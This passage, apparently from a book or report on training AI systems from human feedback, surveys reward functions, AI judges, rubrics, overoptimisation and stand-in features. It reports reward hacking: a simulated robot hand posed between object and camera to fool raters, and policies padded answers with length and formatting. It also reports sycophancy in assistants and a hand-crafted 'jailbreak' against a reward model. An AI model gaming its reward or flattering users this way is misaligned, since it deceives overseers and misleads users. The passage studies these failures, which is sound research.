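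The score of 100 out of 100 also measures only whether the robot flipped. OpenAI had complained that its own formula produced a flip that lacked elegance, and Xie and colleagues did not compare their flip with the one that raters had trained. They acknowledged that code may not be able to cover every aspect of a reward.

Other tasks did need human correction. When GPT-4 wrote a reward for making the four-legged robot Ant lie down, the instruction didn't say which way up it should be, and a person had to specify that after watching the video. A robot arm learned to stack one cube on another but did not let go of it. The person giving feedback said that it should release the cube and then, after a second round of training, that the reward should give more credit for partial progress. In the best case, two rounds of feedback raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The person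 saw only videos and a graph of training progress, not the code, although the researchers played this part themselves. A written correction conveys much more than a choice between two clips, but the person has to be able to say what is wrong, which people find difficult with a quality like elegance.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the trial and error of writing reward functions. GPT-4 read the simulation's source code and wrote 16 reward functions for a task. The program trained a policy on each and measured how well it did the task. GPT-4 then received the best function, with a record of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Five rounds, repeated from five fresh starts, produced 400 reward functions per task. The best ones matched or beat those of human experts on 24 of 29 tasks. Without the record of individual terms, the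 average score fell by 28.6 per cent on the nine tasks where the researchers tested this.

The search needs a measure of success, such as whether a cup has turned by 180 degrees. None of the 29 tasks was a backflip. A program could count completed rotations, but the search would then optimise only that count, and the rest of the flip might not improve.

Ma and colleagues also taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's written comments in place of the measure. They showed 20 people who had not been involved videos of the resulting policy and the policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy shaped by comments. It ran a bit more slowly, but its gait was safer and more stable, as the person had asked.

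In another experiment, starting the search from a human-written reward function always improved the result, even when that function was poor. Ma and colleagues suggested that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. OpenAI's backflip formula fits that description quite well, since rotation and height are sensible things to measure but the weights are guesswork.

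### Image-language models as judges

Reward code can only use quantities that the simulation reports. A model that takes in images can judge what a rater would see. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, a, and a sentence into another list, b. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

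reward = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This score gets closer to 1 the better the picture fits the sentence. A simulated humanoid learned to kneel from the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling", without any human comparisons. The researchers tried eight poses. The robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of attempts, and it never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms.

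A single researcher judged the attempts, counting one as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The method also needed the largest publicly available version of CLIP. On a simpler task, driving a car up a hill, training failed until the researchers gave the car and the hill realistic textures. The original drawing was probably too abstract for CLIP, which had learned from photographs.

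A single image can show any of the eight poses but not a backflip, as the 2017 experiments with single frames had suggested. A reward that scores one image at a time could teach a robot to be upside down, but the score can't reflect how the robot got there.

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) kept the structure of the 2017 method but replaced the human rater with a vision-language model such as GPT-4 Vision. The program shows the model two images and asks it to describe how well each achieves a written goal. It then gives the model its own description and asks which image is better. A reward model learns from these choices as it would from a person's. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trained the policy directly on the vision-language model's preferences. According to that paper, similarity scores like CLIP's are often noisy and inconsistent, and depend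 heavily on how the task is worded and how closely the images resemble the scoring model's training data.

None of these three projects taught a backflip. To judge one, a model would have to follow movement across a clip, as a rater does. In the 2026 project MAPL, a language model compared the movements of a four-legged robot, which is a step towards that. For the backflip, though, GPT-4's reward code is the best evidence that a model can replace the rater.

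### Comparing answers against written principles

With language, the case for replacing raters is stronger, because the judge and the policy can be the same kind of model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) did this for harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 short principles, most of them asking in slightly different words which answer is less harmful, unethical or toxic. They called the set a constitution. The procedure went as follows:

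1. A model that human comparisons had trained to be helpful answered a harmful request, often by complying.
2. The program picked a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its own answer by it, then to rewrite the answer. It repeated this several times with other principles.
3. The researchers trained a pretrained model to imitate the final rewrites.
4. The resulting model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A language model read both, with one of the principles, and chose between them as in a multiple-choice test.
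5. A reward model trained on about 183,000 of these choices, together with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy on its scores.

The judging model gives each option a probability, which carries more information than a single human choice. Suppose it gives option A 0.6 and option B 0.2, with the rest going to other words. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.75 and 0.25. The reward model then learns to predict a 75 per cent chance that A is preferred, which in the Bradley–Terry formula is a reward difference of ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1.

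When the judging model reasoned in writing before choosing, it became overconfident, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited these to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a choice with an original probability of 0.99 produced a reward difference of about 0.4 instead of 4.6. Training on the limited probabilities led to better behaviour.

Raters found the final model less harmful than earlier ones trained entirely on human comparisons, and about as helpful. It was less evasive and tended to explain why it objected to a request, which is close to the "hostage negotiator" behaviour that Anthropic's researchers had wanted earlier in the year. With too much training, the model became preachy and added stock reassurances to its answers.

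These principles use words such as "harmful" and "unethical" without defining them, so no program could apply them. Like the instruction to do a backflip, they rely on concepts that the model has already learned. The researchers could change the emphasis by rewriting a sentence, far more easily than by collecting new comparisons. But the model decided what counted as harmful in each case, and the researchers had chosen the principles rather informally. Anthropic's later constitutions, which are meant to shape a model's character as a whole, are much longer and include the reasons for their principles.

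### Scoring answers with a rubric

A principle like those in *Constitutional AI* applies to every question. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, and usually covers a single question. Since 2025, developers have used rubrics as rewards for questions with no single correct answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by researchers at the data company Scale AI, had a language model write a rubric for each question in medicine and science, usually with a good answer to work from. A second model checked which criteria each of the policy's answers met. The simplest score is:

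score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_n c_n) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, criteria about avoiding a common mistake 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3.

The question from Anthropic's instructions to raters, about introducing a new dog to the family cat, shows how this works. An illustrative rubric for it might have four criteria:

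| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends introducing the animals slowly | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends seeing a vet about serious problems | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Suggests giving the cat somewhere to retreat | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Does not invent personal experience with pets | 0.9 | yes | no |
| Score | | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The weights add up to 2.9. Answer 1 scores 2.6 and answer 2 scores 1.3. Anyone who disagrees with the result can see which criterion produced it, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons outputs only a number.

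The rubric has the same weakness as the backflip formula. If answer 1 also advised holding the cat still while the dog sniffed it, the score would still be 0.90, because no criterion covers that. A rubric for a single question leaves out less than a general rule would, since its author can think about what tends to go wrong with that question. But a policy trained against the rubric is rewarded only for meeting the listed criteria.

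One remedy is to give the judging model the rubric and ask for a single overall score, so that it can consider things the rubric omits. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, this generally worked better than adding up the weights. The best version improved results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, by up to about 30 per cent compared with training on a judge's scores without a rubric. But HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which probably favours a model trained on rubrics. The result is good evidence that training with rubrics helps a model satisfy doctors' criteria, but weaker evidence that doctors would prefer its answers.

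### Recovering principles from comparisons

If people can choose but can't say why, a model might work out their reasons from the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) tried this. A language model read pairs of answers with the human choice marked and proposed principles that might explain the choices, such as a preference for concise answers. A program grouped similar proposals and kept one from each group. For each comparison, a model then checked whether each remaining principle favoured the chosen answer, favoured the rejected one or didn't apply. The few principles that best matched the human choices became the constitution. To test the constitution, the researchers gave it to a language model and asked the model to predict people's choices.

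On ordinary human choices between chatbot answers, the recovered principles gave a strong model little or no advantage, because it could already predict people's preferences fairly well. The principles helped much more when the researchers reversed every choice in the data. The model then did worse than chance without the principles and better than chance with them. A short written list can therefore convey a preference that the model doesn't already have, at least when the preference is as simple as a reversal.

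Prolific, a company that recruits raters, tried to predict people's choices between two responses from scores on a fixed set of features, and failed on 34 per cent of them. This gives an idea of how much such lists miss, though many of the failures were close calls. The company tried three ways to improve the predictions. Having a language model read both responses side by side changed the accuracy by about a percentage point, even when the model also had the rater's own past reasoning. Sorting raters into groups with different tastes did not help, and neither did a method much like *Inverse Constitutional AI*, in which a model explained choices it was shown and the company turned the explanations into new features.

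Some of the remaining 34 per cent is probably inconsistency, which no list of principles could predict, since people don't always make the same choice twice when two answers are about equally good. The rest may be the sort of unlisted detail Polanyi had in mind. Prolific did not want to call it "irreducible taste" too quickly, but its failed attempts make that description more plausible.

Even principles that predict people's choices well may not be the reasons for those choices. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues warned that different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well. If raters tend to choose detailed answers, and detailed answers tend to be long, "choose the longer answer" will predict their choices nearly as well as "choose the more informative one". A person reading the list can spot the difference and remove the principle about length. This is an advantage over a reward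 model, which may have learned to favour length without anyone being able to see it.

### Where machine judges fall short

Harmlessness and backflips are familiar concepts, and people have written a great deal about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on the concept of a good proposal for AI safety research, which few people have and which even they find hard to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

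At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading a proposal. After the discussions, agreement reached 68 per cent on judgements made with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. In an estimated 77 per cent of these pairs, the same proposal also scored higher with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

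The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the winner 60 per cent of the time. The other models' scores were indistinguishable from chance. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than guessing and the order of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to come with general ability.

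Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent, much closer to the human figure.

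The researchers' own written rubric gave a limited improvement, raising Fable 5's score from 46 to 60 per cent and helping most of the other models too. Adding examples of researchers' past judgements helped some models and harmed others. The models' explanations suggest that this was because they often looked for simple patterns, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked, and did not pick up the judgement behind the choices.

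Readers who discussed *TASTE* online objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. One reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Another asked whether models would do better if they could debate as the researchers had. More thinking did help Fable 5, which scored only 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting. These are reasonable objections to treating 60 and 77 per cent as fixed limits, but they don't explain why most other models did not improve with more effort.

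Models do much better at a related skill, designing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding program ran them and reported the results, and the model then decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing for experiments, although the margin of error runs from a slight advantage to more than a fourfold one.

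In *TasteVal*, experiments soon show when a model's idea is poor, whereas nobody has done the research proposed in *TASTE*, so a judgement can only be compared with people's judgements. Most concepts that people can recognise but not define can also be checked only in this second way. Developers can hand over much of the rating to a model, but they still need human comparisons to find out whether it is judging the right thing.

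## Testing whether the system learned the concept or a stand-in

A system can learn the wrong concept even if the rater always picks the better of two answers. If the better answer is usually longer, a reward model can predict most of the rater's choices from length alone. Length is then a stand-in, a feature that correlates with the intended concept in the training examples but is not the concept itself.

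### Many concepts fit the same comparisons

Several reward functions can fit the same data equally well even if the data is unlimited, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). This is harmless if they all lead to the same policy, as when they differ only in scale, but it matters when two reward functions agree on every comparison in the data and still favour different policies.

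In the video game CoinRun, for example, the player has to reach a coin, which is always on the right in the training levels. According to *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), trained agents can confuse getting the coin with running to the right. A rater comparing attempts at these levels would make nearly the same choices with either goal in mind, so thousands more comparisons from them would hardly help. A few comparisons from a level with the coin on the left would help, but someone has to think of including them.

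Optimisation makes the difference between the concept and the stand-in matter. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into two parts:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

Suppose the reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable an answer really is, s is a stand-in, and α is the weight on q. If α is 0.8, the reward depends mostly on q. But if the policy finds a way to raise s by 0.6 while lowering q by 0.1, the reward changes by 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.04, so training favours the worse answer. Training can find such answers even if they are so rare that raters never compared one.

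Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that irrelevant features, noisy choices and missing observations all made reward models more likely to learn the wrong thing. Policies trained on these rewards generally moved away from the behaviour in the comparisons and scored high on the learned reward but low on the true one, much like the policy that missed the spiders in Hero.

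### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this happen with human raters, but tracing the whole curve takes far more judgements than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT work whose score counted as an answer's true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of them. Then they optimised answers against a smaller model and checked the results with the gold one.

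They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and a program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, without any further training. The other way was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, set to zero at the start, followed these curves:

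best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model (this α is unrelated to the weight above). Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how soon the improvement reverses. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it gives:

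| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, true quality peaks when the program chooses from 147 answers. Choosing from 60,000 gives worse results than choosing from ten, although the reward model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues picked the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000.

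The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1, with a score of βd. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, where the divergence (d²) is 7.4 and the score is 1.36. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for the same gain.

Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so they withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy five times larger gained less from the optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising that distance had the same effect as stopping training earlier and did not improve the quality reached at a given distance. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

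Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline on its own. If the score is true quality plus independent noise that varies just as much, and both follow bell curves, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better in true quality. Choosing higher-scoring answers would therefore still improve quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the comparisons, for which a feature such as length no longer indicates quality.

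The gold model is a weak substitute for people, as one of the study's examples shows. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer described a tornado, which the small reward model scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top answer was about potholes, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge. The curves therefore measure how one network's scores diverge from another's. Their general shape matches what Stiennon and colleagues found with people, but the peak may well be in a different place.

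### Overoptimisation since 2022

Overoptimisation also occurs when a system is trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that quality can start to fall before the first pass through the training data is complete. So the late decline reported in *Direct Preference Optimization* was probably overoptimisation.

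Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality from M comparisons can't exceed:

σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

Here σ measures how much answers vary in quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given question. If p is 0.01 and K is large, the gain is at most 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million, so a hundred times as many comparisons raises the limit by little more than a third. The formula also suggests how far to train, because raising K much above the logarithm adds risk without any possible gain.

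The simplified model treats the quality of each answer as independent, but a real reward model generalises from one answer to similar ones. Even so, a curve of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. The experiments again used a gold model, this one with 70 billion parameters.

The proof assumes that researchers choose the pairs before knowing anything about the answers' quality, so its limit does not apply to online feedback, in which raters compare the policy's newest behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated that covering the same distance in k stages, with a new reward model for each, would add βd ln k to the final score if the constants stayed the same. In a toy problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model was accurate for the first policy but soon became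 less accurate as the policy changed, and true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on examples like the policy's current behaviour restored its accuracy, and three rounds led to a nearly optimal policy.

### Length, formatting and other stand-ins

The best-documented stand-in is the length of an answer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons. They sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band, to separate the effect of length from everything else. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, training raised the average length from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained when answers of similar length were compared. That share was 27 per cent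 for a set of machine-made comparisons of conversations and 53 per cent for technical answers ranked by readers' votes.

The researchers then removed the reward model and trained policies only to approach a target length. On WebGPT, language models acting as raters preferred the length-trained policy's answers to the starting model's 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training. On the other datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. The simulated raters' liking for long answers does not fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time on WebGPT, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target.

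Raters showed only a slight preference for length, choosing the longer WebGPT answer 55.7 per cent of the time. Yet the reward model's scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Its predictions for most pairs stayed close to even, and when it strongly favoured one answer, rightly or wrongly, that answer tended to be the longer one. It had apparently learned most from a minority of easy pairs in which raters preferred the longer answer.

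No correction worked on all three datasets. One was to balance the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the technical questions, this produced shorter answers that the simulated raters preferred. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, and on the third dataset its scores still correlated with length. Longer answers can be more informative, so removing the effect of length entirely may also reduce quality. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, still combines its reward model's score with a length penalty.

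Researchers checked for length because they had noticed answers getting longer, but Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for stand-ins without deciding in advance what they might be. Their program represents the content of each answer in a pair as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses such numbers as a few active features, then finds 32 ways the answers tend to differ. A language model describes each feature in words, and a statistical model estimates how it affects people's choices between answers of equal length.

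Headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points on LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbot answers. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered that chance by 48 points. These preferences are not necessarily mistakes, because good formatting can make an answer easier to use, but a model can add headings to a poor answer as easily as to a good one.

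Some of the features show how a reward model can learn the wrong concept from correct choices. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The questions had nothing to do with sustainability, so the raters were right to mark those answers down. Hostility to the environment was probably not the reason, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where they are relevant. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Raters may have been rejecting evasion, but a reward model could learn to penalise admissions of doubt.

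Small verbal habits can have the same effect. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

### Held-out comparisons and benchmarks

The easiest test is to check the system on comparisons held back from training, as Christiano and colleagues did to detect memorising. This can't detect a stand-in that works equally well on the held-out pairs. In CoinRun, for example, a reward for running right would pass perfectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes more generally that a reward model must also be reliable in the situations that optimisation will lead the policy into, and the existing comparisons may include none of these.

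Benchmarks for reward models use new questions and deliberately chosen wrong answers. *RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), has 1,865 questions in six areas: facts, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most questions, the reward model has to give one right answer a higher score than three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The best reward model in the study averaged 84 per cent, but only 66 per cent on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

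A high score mainly shows that the reward model can detect errors the benchmark's designers knew how to check, though a low score can reveal a particular weakness. Malik and colleagues chose accuracy over human preferences because preferences are subjective. This makes the results more reliable, though it leaves out much of what people recognise but can't define.

How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts the result of optimising against it depends on the optimisation method. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests, and the reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. They then trained policies by reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Those with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some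 of the top scorers hardly helped, mostly because the researchers had built them from a different starting model than the policy's. This happened even when the two starting models were closely related. Other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

The outcomes in that study came from standard tests, many in subjects like mathematics and programming, so the 0.87 does not show that benchmarks predict what people would prefer. The Chinese benchmark in *Cheems* (2025) comes closer to showing this. Human raters judged 32 answers to each of 87 instructions, and the researchers checked which benchmarks predicted the quality of the answers that 26 reward models picked. The benchmark labelled by people predicted this better than versions labelled by GPT-4o. Prediction is weak for the preferences of individual users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the new benchmark's ranking of reward models had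 a correlation of only 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning, and two alternatives did worse.

One reason is that a benchmark counts every error equally, whereas an error affects training only if the policy is likely to give the answer in question. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that some errors even help. In the simplest version of their analysis, training pushes an answer's probability up or down with a strength of:

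(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.5 with probability 0.3, an excellent one worth 1 with probability 0.01, and worthless ones the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.16. The push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008 for the excellent one, so training first concentrates on the mediocre answer and may stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the average falls to 0.01, and the mediocre answer loses probability while the excellent one gains it. A benchmark might count this error as a failure even though it helps training.

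Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to weight each error by how much it would harm a particular policy. The adjusted versions usually predicted the trained model's quality better, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can test a suspected stand-in directly by changing it while keeping everything else the same. If padding an answer with empty sentences raises its score, the reward model is rewarding length. The questions about precise instructions in *RewardBench 2* work similarly, because Malik and colleagues checked that obeying the instruction had not made the answer worse in other respects.

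The benchmark's questions with several right answers test whether the reward model ignores differences that don't matter. If a question asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" should score about the same. A reward model gets credit when the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), reward models can be good at telling right answers from wrong ones and still score equally good answers differently. A policy can learn to exploit these differences, so they don't just average out as noise.

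This kind of test gives the clearest evidence about a single feature, but someone has to suspect the feature first. Changing only that feature is also hard, because removing the bullet points from an answer, for instance, can also make it harder to follow.

### Fresh raters and new situations

Asking people to judge the optimised policy's answers checks the result that matters. The raters should not be people whose choices trained the reward model, and they should compare answers from several stages of training, since quality may have peaked and then fallen. If the reward model's score rose between two stages but raters prefer the answers from the earlier stage, the policy has been overoptimised.

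Fresh raters can notice that something went wrong without identifying what. They can also approve of a policy that learned a stand-in. Simulated raters scored the policies that Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone about as well as ordinary ones, and human raters might well have liked them too. Researchers can't use a win rate to tell whether a policy learned the concept or the stand-in as long as both lead to good answers on the questions asked.

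New situations can show whether a system learned the concept or a stand-in. In CoinRun, the designer can test this by moving the coin. For a robot, one option is to show the reward model examples of failure. *Position* (2026), which argues that robot reward models need more examples of bad behaviour, tested three advanced models on videos of real robots failing. All three gave rewards that rose throughout, even as the robot failed, because they relied on signs of progress that usually accompany success. On simple tasks such as picking up and placing an object, reward models ranked pairs of attempts correctly 72 to 77 per cent of the time, but on complex tasks their accuracy was close to chance.

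A reward model can also generalise further than its training data would suggest. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer gave harmful advice on topics such as medicine, finance or home repairs. The models then favoured harmful answers to general questions as well, while a control trained on a harmless preference did not. Tests on the original topics alone would have missed this spread.

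A single failure in a new situation is enough to show that the system learned something other than the concept, but a system that passes every test may still have learned a stand-in that gives the same answers as the concept in the situations tested.

### Looking inside the reward model

Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal stand-ins that nobody thought to test for. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to find the internal features that raise or lower its score most. The researchers used what they found to write a "jailbreak" answer by hand. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders to detect and reduce preferences that rest on unreliable shortcuts.

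The next step after finding a feature is to test whether it matters, by changing it and retraining the model. Movva and colleagues did this with the LMArena data, where they found that users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on these votes picked the right answer to only 8.9 per cent of the safety questions in *RewardBench 2*, well below chance. When the researchers reversed up to 1,000 of the votes in which the feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2 per cent, with no significant loss in other areas. The experiment shows that this feature had shaped the reward model, but not whether the users had voted wrongly.

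The descriptions are incomplete, however. The features that Movva and colleagues found achieved 67 per cent of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. At least one feature matched the rater's explanation in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random. The unexplained part could be a subtle aspect of quality that has no short description, or it could be another stand-in, and we can't yet tell which by inspection.

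## When raters approve of the wrong thing

In one of the 2017 experiments, OpenAI's researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Raters watching the videos approved, so training reinforced the pose. OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped raters judge depth.

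Most of the usual checks for a stand-in would have missed this. The raters were judging the policy's newest behaviour, and a reward model could have predicted their choices perfectly. Fresh raters watching through the same camera would probably have approved too. Comparisons teach a system what raters approve of given what they can see, which may differ from what they would approve of if they saw everything. The researchers could fix the problem with the white lines because they already knew what the raters were getting wrong.

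With language models, raters are more likely to lack knowledge or time than a good view. They may approve of an answer because they don't know it is false, or because they like being told they are right.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy in a language model means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found it in all of them. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

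To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

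A second test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 rated an answer that convincingly agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the error above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

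These raters did not hold the misconceptions, so they had no reason to feel flattered. They had no internet access and apparently could not always tell which answer was true. Sharma and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by choosing, from 4,096 attempts at each agreeing answer, the one a reward model scored highest.

Reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while best-of-n sampling with the same reward model reduced others. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' comparisons cannot be the only source. Adding a user's request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation led the reward model to select less sycophantic answers, so it could apparently detect some of the flattery it otherwise rewarded.

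### How a slight preference grows

Agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault, and early measurements often failed to separate the two cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On 299 test cases, its verdict matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time. They applied it to three collections of human comparisons:

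| Comparisons | Chosen answer agreed more | Equal | Chosen answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| LMArena votes | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

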